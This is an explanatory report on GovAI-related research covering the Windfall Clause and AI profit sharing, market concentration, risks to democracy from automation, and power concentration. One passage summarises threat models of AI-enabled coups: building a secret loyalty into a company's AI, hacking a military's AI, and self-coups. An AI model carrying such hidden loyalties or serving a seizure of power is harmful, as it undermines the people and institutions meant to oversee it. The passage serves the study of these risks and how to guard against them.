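If people can no longer live on wages, the profits of AI companies are an obvious alternative source of income. GovAI's best-known proposal for sharing them is the *Windfall Clause*, under which AI firms would commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits.

The idea goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's *common good principle* holds that people should build superintelligence only for the benefit of everyone, guided by ethical ideals that most people share. A firm could act on this by promising to share with all of humanity whatever it earned above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the suggestion into a draft policy. Garfinkel and Dafoe were among the six authors, and OpenAI was one of the funders.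 The six thought the Clause deserved more investigation but were not very confident that firms should adopt it.

### Why a firm might sign early

Promising to give away part of a fortune costs a firm little while the fortune is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in 2010 dollars. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year under their schedule. They discount all those payments at 10 percent a year, multiply by the 1 percent chance, and get a cost of about $650 million. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million in cash that year.

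The cost rises quickly as windfall profits become more likely. With a 10 percent chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the formula gives about $170 billion. A firm that expects such profits therefore has much more reason to refuse to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

A firm that signed could hope for goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that a government would seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also describe Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. It feared criticism and nationalization, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined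 because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

### What a firm would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a windfall against the size of the world economy, because a trillion-dollar profit may be less remarkable in 2060 than it is now. Their indicative threshold is a yearly pre-tax profit of at least 1 percent of world output. They found no firm in history that had reached it. The state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only existing firm above 0.1 percent, and Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent.

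Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on the profit in that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm earning 2 percent of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1 percent, 1 percent of the next 0.9 percent, and 20 percent of the remaining 1 percent. The total is 0.009 + 0.2 = 0.209 percent of world output, or about 10 percent of the firm's profit. If world output is $120 trillion, roughly its current level, the schedule gives these amounts:

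| Share of world output | Yearly profit | Donation | Part of profit donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $600 billion | $5 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

The small payments below 1 percent let the firm and the recipients practice while little is at stake. They would also help show a court that the firm meant to be bound. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the schedule as a proof of concept. The alternatives they list include payments based on a company's stock market value and payments in shares.

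### Whether directors may sign and what would bind them

Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts seldom second-guess a business decision, but they expect corporate gifts to be reasonable in size. Their guide is the federal tax code, which at the time let companies deduct donations of up to 10 percent of taxable income. Under the clause, a firm with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would give slightly more than 10 percent of them, and a firm with larger profits would give a much higher share.

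O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company had recently been worth about $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for such a small company, but in 2005 nobody could count on the options becoming so valuable. The argument is weaker for a firm that already has a realistic chance of a windfall, because its directors could not call an expected cost of $170 billion small.

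The promise would be an ordinary contract if the organization receiving the money took on duties in return, such as setting up aid programs. Even without such duties, American courts tend to enforce promises to charities, though some states require the charity to have acted on the promise. Shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge the Clause, and a court would be reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent recipient. O'Keefe and colleagues know of no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporate donation, but they acknowledge that a court could depart from precedent for a contract as unusual as the Clause.

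### Who would distribute the money, and to whom

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the money should go to countries or individuals, and whether the poorest should come first. They describe three bodies that could distribute it. The first is a fund whose expert managers would pay for the projects that do the most for human welfare. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and an outside party could sue them for misusing the money. The second is a trust that would hold the money for every living person and could pay it out in cash. The third would finance teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, overseen by a board that might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives.

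The choice matters because each person would get little if the money were split equally among everyone. Dividing $251 billion a year among 8.2 billion people would give each about $31, which would not replace anyone's wages. Dividing it among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would give each about $310, a large sum for someone who lives on a few dollars a day. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a finding by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. But a firm's own country may object if most of the money goes abroad.

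### Ways out of the promise

A firm could try to book its profits in a subsidiary that hadn't signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign for the whole group and count the group's combined profits. A firm could also sell its AI to a company outside the Clause, but the sale price would count as profit. If the AI were worth $3 trillion to the firm, selling it for less would leave shareholders worse off than keeping it.

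Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, still expected firms to find loopholes. In a 2020 critique, reproduced in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike imagined a firm with profits of $11 trillion a year that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the Clause for a single year. If the drafters had spent $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one, and Leike doubted that courts had ever dealt with a ratio far above a thousand to one. Leike admitted the numbers were made up. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, such a firm would owe only about $2 trillion, which is still 200,000 times the drafting budget. One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because past some point the outcome depends more on the judge and the evidence. That is probably true of a lawsuit, but a firm with trillions of dollars could also lobby to change the law.

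A law student describes another weakness in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law. Suppose a developer close to a windfall sells the rights to its technology to a buyer who acts in good faith. A court would not undo the sale, so the recipients could only claim damages. These would depend on how likely the windfall was, and a judge who found the idea outlandish might dismiss it as "remote speculation". Breaking the contract would therefore usually be cheaper for the developer than keeping it, because it might never have to pay. The student suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or having the firm promise shares, because a court is more likely to order it to hand those over, but doesn't consider these fixes foolproof.

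This problem undermines the case for the directors. They may sign because a windfall is unlikely, but that also makes the promise easy to break. The risk that a firm will break it is greatest shortly before a windfall, because anyone can calculate what the firm owes once it has reported the profits.

A firm that earned 2 percent of world output might also be too powerful for any court to control. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it could bribe or threaten officials, or use its technology to win every case. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach and giving recipients part ownership of the firm, or even access to its AI in litigation. They accept that the rule of law depends on much more than one contract.

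### Taxes, investors and control

Governments could tax the profits instead. Taxes have more democratic legitimacy, and firms can't opt out of them. O'Keefe and colleagues agree, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause. But they think such a tax is politically infeasible, and that a national tax would mostly benefit the country where the winning firm is based. They also expect a firm with a windfall to lobby hard against new taxes, which is a reason to get a commitment beforehand. This last argument is the weakest, since a firm strong enough to defeat a tax could probably get out of a contract too.

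Investors might prefer a rival that hadn't signed the Windfall Clause, because it could offer them all of its windfall profits. The more public-spirited firm would then fall behind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the recipients could get shares, while new investors bought a different class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. They write that the Clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created bad incentives.

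The Clause would also leave the firm in control of its AI, and perhaps give it some say over the donations, which O'Keefe and colleagues think might persuade more firms to sign. They want accountable bodies to decide where the money goes, but largely set aside who should control the technology. One alternative they discuss, the *Sovereign Automation Fund*, would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone votes as well as dividends. It would be very expensive, and directors can often stop a buyer from acquiring even 10 to 15 percent of a company's shares.

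### How the Clause could make a race safer

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the Clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which teams can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner gives a share *t* of the prize to good causes, which makes losing less painful. *Donation enmity*, *w*, measures how much firms dislike seeing the money go to those causes. It is 0 if they value donated money as much as their own and 1 if donating it is as bad as a disaster. The Clause reduces the enmity between firms, *e*, to

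*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *tw*).

If the winner pledges the whole prize, enmity falls to zero and nobody has a reason to cut corners. Each firm then gets a payoff of 1 − *w* for certain, so it will sign if this is more than it could expect from the race without the Clause. Bova and colleagues' formulas give the results below for firms that sign before the race and later learn one another's capabilities, with a maximum capability of 2:

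| Race | Chance of disaster without the Clause | Firms sign if a donated dollar is worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, half enmity | 23% | 58 cents |
| Three firms, half enmity | 32% | 46 cents |
| Two firms, full enmity | 42% | 29 cents |
| Three firms, full enmity | 53% | 16 cents |

Firms are therefore more willing to sign when competition is more dangerous. In the last race, a firm expects to gain so little that it would pledge the entire prize even if it valued a donated dollar at only 16 cents. The Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit from the others' promises without making one itself. Bova and colleagues warn against making a race more dangerous to get signatures, because the negotiations could fail.

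Firms may also want to sign after they learn who is ahead. In the earlier example with two teams and full enmity, Team A led by 0.3 and won, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If both teams valued donated money half as much as their own, a pledge to donate 82 percent of the prize would remove the danger. Team A's expected payoff would rise from 0.30 to 0.59, and Team B's from 0 to 0.41.

These pledges are far larger than the ones in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule. That schedule sets a rate of about 10 percent for a firm earning 2 percent of world output, which would lower the chance of disaster only from 70 to about 68 percent. A team so far ahead that it can already take every precaution would lose by signing, even though it is the most likely to have a windfall to share. The Clause as drafted is therefore mainly a way to share money, and a version meant to slow a race would need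 much larger pledges.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI has probably come closest to making such a promise. In 2019, it set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as a precedent.

The cap lasted six years, until OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 that gave investors ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of a large investment conditional on the change. The Foundation probably does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, because it shares in the company's value from the first dollar. If OpenAI became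 so successful that investors' returns would have exceeded the caps, the Foundation would probably get much less than under the old arrangement. The change fits O'Keefe and colleagues' warnings that a promise gets more expensive as success becomes more likely and that investors may prefer firms without one.

Even a Windfall Clause with no loopholes would have raised nothing from OpenAI by late 2026. Under the clause's schedule, a firm owes nothing until its yearly profit passes about $120 billion, and The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). But OpenAI was already changing how people worked, and a company can put people out of work or take over a market while it is still losing money. A trigger based on stock market value would apply sooner, but O'Keefe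 and colleagues point out that a firm might then have to pay when it had no profits.

### Public wealth funds

A company without profits can still hand over shares, and several proposals made in 2026 rely on this. In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could pay its returns directly to citizens. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026), OpenAI and President Trump favored voluntary donations of shares, which some industry sources expected to be 1 to 5 percent of each company. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading company give 5 percent.

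Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they would pay in shares (Fortune, 2026). In a survey described in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 percent supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund.

LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left* values Sanders's stake at $7 trillion. That is about $20,000 for each American, compared with about $2,000 if the same companies gave 5 percent. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, each person would get roughly $800 a year under Sanders's plan and $80 under Altman's. Neither is close to a living income at today's share prices, but both would grow if AI companies earned a much larger part of national income.

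The legal basis for giving the public a stake is unsettled. In June, Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed. The LPE Project argues that Congress could collect a tax in shares, because in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that American companies might demand compensation if the government took their shares.

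Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds, such as oil in Norway. For example, Norway spreads its oil money across thousands of foreign companies, while an AI fund would hold a few risky stocks. This risk matters less if the fund is meant to insure people against losing their jobs to AI than if the government relies on it for ordinary spending, because the shares would probably be worth most when AI was replacing the most workers.

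The Windfall Trust, a research group that shares its name with one of the proposals sketched by O'Keefe and colleagues, wants a global fund. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes it as one in which everyone born on Earth would own a share. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova makes the trust's case for a global dividend and for planning it now.

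Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarizes a policy framework from Anthropic that ties government help to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, children, young adults and exposed workers would get investment accounts that include shares in AI companies. At 10 percent, the government would extend unemployment insurance, and above historical peaks it would move toward a basic income. The trust notes that Anthropic has not promised to share its own equity with the public. It says one sign of whether the framework is a "credible commitment or cheap talk" would be whether the company does so when it goes public.

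### Sharing with other countries

The girl in the Azerbaijani village in Bostrom and colleagues' example would receive nothing from the American funds. In GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues consider what governments and companies could share across borders besides money: computing power and data for building AI, or access to finished AI systems.

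Dennis and colleagues find three main motives behind calls to share AI's benefits: supporting growth and development in poorer countries, helping countries shape their own technological future, and pursuing geopolitical aims, such as winning partners for AI governance. These motives favor different options. Money can help poor people quickly but leaves their country dependent on foreign AI. Access to a finished model can improve schools and clinics sooner than a national AI industry could, but the supplier can withdraw it. Computing power gives a country more independence but also makes it easier to build something dangerous. A government that shares AI to gain allies may pass over the poorest countries because they have little to offer in return.

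Sharing can also be part of a bargain over safety. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to design, for the reasons Dafoe gave when he compared AI with nuclear energy. Providing access through a supplier's data centers would help, since the supplier could watch for misuse, but the receiving country would have to trust the supplier with its data.

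## How AI could concentrate economic and political power

*Power concentration* means a shift of economic, political or military control to a few actors whom others can no longer check. Sharing profits would not necessarily prevent it, because a company that gave away half its profits could still decide who may use its AI and on what terms. GovAI's researchers have mostly studied power concentration in markets, asking whether a handful of companies will end up supplying the best AI. They have paid less attention to what happens to democracy if governments and the rich no longer need most people's work.

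### Why a few companies might supply the best models

*Foundation models* are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable ones tends toward natural monopoly. Jai Vipra wrote the paper during a GovAI fellowship.

Their main reason, which Dafoe had also given in 2018, is that a model is expensive to build and cheap to copy. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more. If a company spends $100 million on training and 1 cent on each task the model performs, its average cost over 10 billion tasks is 2 cents. A rival with the same expenses and an equally good model, but only 1 billion tasks, has an average cost of 11 cents. The larger company could therefore charge 5 cents, make a profit and drive the rival out. Vipra and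 Korinek note that a single producer would in one sense be efficient, because nobody would pay to train the same model twice. But it would also have great power over prices.

The same model can plan a holiday and check a program for errors, so a developer that leads in models has an advantage in many industries. Vipra and Korinek write that, in the extreme case, developers may be competing for the entire economy.

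The inputs are scarce too. Large technology companies hold most of the emails, searches and videos that people produce online. Advanced chips are expensive and sometimes in short supply, and few engineers know how to build the most capable models, so a newcomer has to hire them away from the leaders. Scarcity is less of a problem for developers content to stay somewhat behind the leaders, and Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among them.

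They also worried about *vertical integration*, in which one company owns several stages of production. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Google trained models on its own chips and built those models into Gmail. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to a few partners, including the payments company Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive had invested. Integration like this could let a monopoly in models spread into markets where customers would otherwise have a choice.

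Concentration has some advantages for safety. As in the race models, a dominant developer has less reason to rush, and it bears more of the damage if its product fails. But a flaw in its model would affect every business that relies on it, and the developer could ruin some of those businesses by cutting them off. Vipra and Korinek therefore wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers, and regulators to treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

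Korinek and Vipra later became less confident about monopoly. A version of their paper presented to an economic policy panel in April 2024 (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) predicted only "a tendency towards concentration". By October, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) described "fierce competition among the leading players". *Neural Network Effects* (2024), a summary of that paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted at least 14 companies in the field. The version of the paper published in 2025 says that economies of scale "may" lead to concentration.

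The underlying economics had not changed. High fixed costs keep out companies that can't raise the money, but investors had been willing to cover those costs for several firms. Korinek and Vipra now worried more about *tipping*, where several firms compete until one gets far enough ahead to take nearly the whole market. They also discussed how concentration could turn into an ["unprecedented accumulation of power"](*Concentrating Intelligence*) as AI became more transformative.

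### Lively model markets and lasting bottlenecks

In its 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. Eight developers now each offer the best performance available at some price point, compared with two developers three years earlier, and they typically keep that position for only a few months.

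This seems to count against the prediction of natural monopoly, but it is only a partial test because the OECD's measure includes any developer whose model is the cheapest at its level of quality, even a modest one. Some of the eight may therefore be the competitors behind the frontier that Vipra and Korinek expected. The OECD's finding that companies have also repeatedly overtaken one another in capability is better evidence against monopoly.

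The costs may also have changed, because AI agents use far more computation per task than chatbots do. If each task in the earlier example cost 50 cents to run, the large company's average cost would be 51 cents and the small one's 60. The small company could overcome that gap with a somewhat better product. But training costs have also risen, so how much this helps smaller companies depends on which cost has grown faster.

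Markets further up the supply chain are much less competitive, so a developer can lose its technical lead within months and still pay the same cloud company. The OECD cites 2023 figures that give three companies 74 percent of the world's cloud market and Nvidia 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips most AI runs on. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

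The OECD expects these structural risks to grow. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. The OECD also warns that selective access to the most capable models can favor large incumbents. Anthropic had a good security reason for giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, but a bank or software company outside that group was still at a disadvantage.

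### When governments want a national champion

Antitrust law is the usual remedy for too much market power. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, asked whether governments would still enforce antitrust law against AI companies they considered important for national security. His GovAI study, *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, looks for precedents in American history.

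Security arguments can weaken antitrust enforcement but do not always defeat it, as two cases against the telephone company AT&T show. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case and kept its manufacturing arm, after the Defense Department had argued on its behalf. In 1981 the Defense Department again asked the Justice Department to drop a case against AT&T, but the prosecutors carried on, and the settlement broke the company up.

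In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe assess how strategic an asset is by multiplying three factors: how important it is, how large its externalities are, and how far its benefits go to one country rather than to everyone. An asset that scores zero on any factor is therefore not strategic. Wheat is important, for example, but a government has little reason to treat it as strategic if the country can buy it from dozens of sellers.

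Ding and Dafoe describe three forms these externalities can take. In the *cumulative* form, early leaders build up advantages that others struggle to match, as with jet engines. In the *infrastructure* form, a technology raises productivity across the economy in ways its producer can't charge for. In the *dependency* form, a foreign supplier could cut a country off. Advanced chips fit the dependency form well, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of them. Foundation models fit the infrastructure form better, and they fit the cumulative form only if leads last longer than the OECD has found so far.

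Ding and Dafoe also warn that people use the word "strategic" to promote their own agendas. For example, Vipra and Korinek observe that competition with China has become a rhetorical tool for technology companies' lobbyists.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), an essay by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, describes a worst case rather than a forecast and does not model it formally. In this scenario, the US government wants to beat China and badly needs economic growth to pay for pensions and health care. It exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, helps to finance them, guards their secrets and limits competition among them. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies then buy up suppliers and customers until they have absorbed much of the economy, which Carvalho calls an "AI black hole".

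Companies outside the black hole face what economists call a *hold-up problem*. Once they depend on an AI supplier, it can raise its price by an amount that depends on whether they can go elsewhere. Suppose an accounting firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. After the staff have gone, the supplier could charge almost $10 million before rehiring became worthwhile. But if a rival sold a similar model for $2 million and switching cost $1 million, the supplier could charge no more than about $3 million.

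Carvalho accepts this, and wrote that cheap AI had become more likely since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If AI does become cheap, the profits might go to companies that build popular applications, much as the internet's profits went to Google and Facebook rather than to equipment makers. The OECD's evidence supports this milder scenario for models, but not for chips and cloud computing.

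### Whether automation would undermine democracy

Garfinkel warns of a political danger in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), an essay on his personal blog. He asks whether democracy will be as common in a thousand years as it is today, assuming people still exist and largely govern themselves.

He begins by noting that states have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for about two hundred of them. Trends of that length often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece faded after a few centuries, and European witch-hunting rose and collapsed between about 1500 and the early 1700s. Someone who knew only this history would have little reason to expect democracy to last.

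The next premise comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that democracy spreads when elites have less to fear from it and more to fear from refusing it. Industrialization made democracy less threatening to elites because a factory, unlike a landowner's estate, can't be divided up and still produce, and because manufacturers could threaten to build elsewhere. Factory owners also benefited from taxpayer-funded schools. Refusing democracy became riskier because workers had gathered in cities, where they could organize, and states needed them for mass armies.

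Garfinkel then assumes that machines will eventually do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would lose their force, and governments might automate the suppression of protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large population living on welfare could vote for heavy redistribution, and educating that population would no longer make anyone richer.

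Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruling elite has an income of 100. Democracy would cost it 20 in taxes, while refusing democracy brings a 25 percent chance of a revolt that would cost it 90. The expected cost of refusing is 22.5, so the elite accepts democracy. If automation cuts the chance of revolt to 5 percent, the expected cost of refusing falls to 4.5, and the elite keeps power.

Garfinkel first estimated an 80 percent chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies. He later lowered his estimate to 65 percent, a number he described as "mostly made-up".

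The essay's premise that democracy has been rare in history is the easiest to attack. One reader replied that for most of human existence people lived in small bands that made decisions together, so dictatorship is the exception. Another reader cited research suggesting that many of those bands were less equal than anthropologists used to think. Democracy looks rare if we count only states but may not if we count all human societies, and we can't tell from history alone which count is right.

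The economic theory also has gaps. Garfinkel admits it can't explain why India has long been a democracy and China has not. He also mentions a competing account by Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in which wealthy people without political power support democracy because they fear rulers more than they fear voters. On that account, the owners of AI companies might still want elections and courts to protect them from the government. They would have much less reason to want that protection if they had already merged with the government, as in Carvalho's scenario.

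The argument assumes that automation will reduce workers' bargaining power, which need not mean low pay. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, people earn more on average than before, but growth no longer depends on them. A general strike would then do very little harm to the owners of computing power. Until automation is complete, however, workers may become more important, because everything else depends on the tasks people still do. The assumption therefore concerns a later stage of automation than most of today's debate about jobs does.

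Carvalho thinks that stage could come sooner because people may stop learning. A student who reads that an AI system beats 85 percent of human programmers has less reason to study programming, which leaves fewer skilled people to compete with the next system. This argument is speculative, and it runs against current evidence that AI makes many workers more productive.

The evidence on repression is stronger. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it. This supports the claim that AI can make protest less threatening to governments, though the evidence comes from a country that was already authoritarian.

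The example of a dictatorship deciding whether to hold elections also leaves out the risk that elites would take in trying to overturn an established democracy. Another reader pointed to research suggesting that democracies become fairly resistant to coups once established. Garfinkel doubted that this would protect them for centuries after the conditions that produced them had gone. He also thought automation could help democracies. If everyone became vastly richer, elites might mind redistribution less. Machines that counted votes and enforced laws could make democratic institutions harder to subvert, though they could also protect a dictatorship.

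Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) raises a more immediate concern. Training AI takes so much capital that technology companies have a growing interest in *regulatory capture*, meaning influence over the agencies meant to regulate them. That could weaken democratic control long before machines replaced most workers.

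### Spreading access and steering computing power

An obvious response is to "democratize" AI, a word people use in different ways. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger, Garfinkel, Dafoe and two colleagues, separates four meanings: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, or have a say in how companies and governments control it.

Wider use of AI, wider development, shared profits and democratic governance don't always go together. The price cuts that the OECD measured spread the use of AI without giving users any of the profits or any say in how it is governed. A company that publishes its model lets many more people develop AI, but if most of the public would have preferred to keep that model restricted, the decision to publish is hardly democratic. Seger and colleagues therefore argue that wider access is no substitute for democratic governance. Sharing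 profits is no substitute either, since a public wealth fund can pay dividends to citizens who have no votes in the companies it owns.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper whose authors include Anderljung and O'Keefe, proposes computing power as a more direct tool. Chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and few companies make them. Governments could therefore use computing power to see who is developing advanced AI, enforce rules, and influence who gets to build what. For example, they could give university researchers time on public machines, or steer computing power toward projects with broad benefits and away from dangerous ones.

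The proposal depends on the same bottlenecks that worry the OECD. If hundreds of companies made advanced chips, no government could easily decide where the chips went. A competition authority that opened up the chip market would therefore weaken this form of control. An agency that allocated chips would itself hold a great deal of power, and the paper warns that poorly designed controls could centralize power. Vipra and Korinek add that limits on large amounts of computing power burden newcomers more than established companies.

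### Coups, gradual disempowerment and entrenchment

The 2018 agenda listed robust totalitarianism as a catastrophic risk, but most of the detailed work on how anyone might seize power with AI has come from outside GovAI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let someone seize power without human supporters. Their argument extends Dafoe's point about soldiers who refuse to crush a protest, because a coup also needs the cooperation of officials.

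Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a takeover. A head of state could openly deploy AI that obeys only that person. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its AI. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan and carry out the takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders might hack into a military's AI and take control of it, and that people already in office might use it for a *self-coup*, in which an elected government makes itself permanent.

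*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes a simple model of how one country or company could outgrow the others. Suppose an economy grows according to *E*(*t*) = *e*<sup>*t*<sup>*n*</sup></sup>, and one group is half a period ahead on the same curve. With *n* = 1, growth is steady and the leader's economy stays 1.65 times as large. With *n* = 2, growth accelerates, and the leader's economy is only 1.3 times as large at the start, but 3.5 times after one period, 9.5 times after two and 26 times after three. A small head start therefore becomes dominance without theft or violence, provided the laggard can't copy the leader. So far, though, competitors in the market for AI models have usually caught up within months.

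*Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and their co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over these roles one by one, that dependence weakens, and each change makes the next easier. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, who then find it harder to slow the process. Carvalho describes a related problem for taxation. A rich family might convert its car factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, which would leave no sales or wages to tax.

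The coup scenario involves identifiable people whom others can try to stop. Davidson and colleagues suggest checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and ensuring that no single group has sole access to the most capable ones. Gradual disempowerment is closer to a collective action problem, so removing one ambitious leader would change little.

Stead and Hobbs offer a test for when concentration becomes extreme. AI has to help a single actor or a small group gain power, that power has to severely disempower most people, and the result has to become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Applied to the cases above, the test gives these results:

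| Case | A small group gains power through AI | Most people lose power | The change is entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in AI chips | Yes | No | No, since rivals and regulators can still act |
| Carvalho's AI black hole | Yes | Probably | Possibly, if the state protects it |
| A successful AI-enabled coup | Yes | Yes | Only if the new rulers can do without human support |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Yes | Probably |

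The definition fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because everyone could lose control without any small group gaining it. It is more useful for judging how alarming a large market share is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections or rivals fail to correct it. The accounts of coups and gradual disempowerment are attempts to explain this, but neither is supported by a case in which AI has already had that effect.

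### How much of this GovAI has studied

GovAI has contributed a good deal to the economic side of the subject over its history. O'Keefe's study and the papers on strategic assets, market concentration, democratization and computing power all appeared between 2020 and 2024 and had GovAI staff, fellows or affiliates among their authors.

GovAI has published less on power concentration recently. Its annual report for 2025 describes six workstreams, on risk management, threat modeling, US policy, economics, regulation and AI agents. None of the 36 entries in its list of outputs for that year has power concentration in the title. Three have titles on related subjects, two on sharing AI's benefits between countries and one on sharing the wealth from AI. Titles are only a rough guide, and a report on regulating AI developers may well discuss their power. But GovAI would probably have named the subject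 somewhere if it considered it a priority.

GovAI planned work for 2026 on how states use AI. This could bring its research closer to the coup scenarios, because some of them begin with a head of state.

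## The framework for societal adaptation

Software patches, air filters and unemployment insurance reduce the damage from AI without changing the AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues gave these measures a common name and organized them into one framework. Three of the five authors, including Anderljung, worked at GovAI. The others were Gabriel Mukobi of Stanford and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. The authors revised the paper in January 2025.

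Bernardi and colleagues define *societal adaptation* as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. A *capability-modifying intervention* changes which capabilities developers create or who gets access to them. They write that efforts to deal with fairly simple AI systems already rely largely on adaptation, while those for more advanced systems concentrate on capabilities.

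### Five steps to harm

The framework divides the way AI does harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm. An initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. The running example is *spear phishing*, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular victim.

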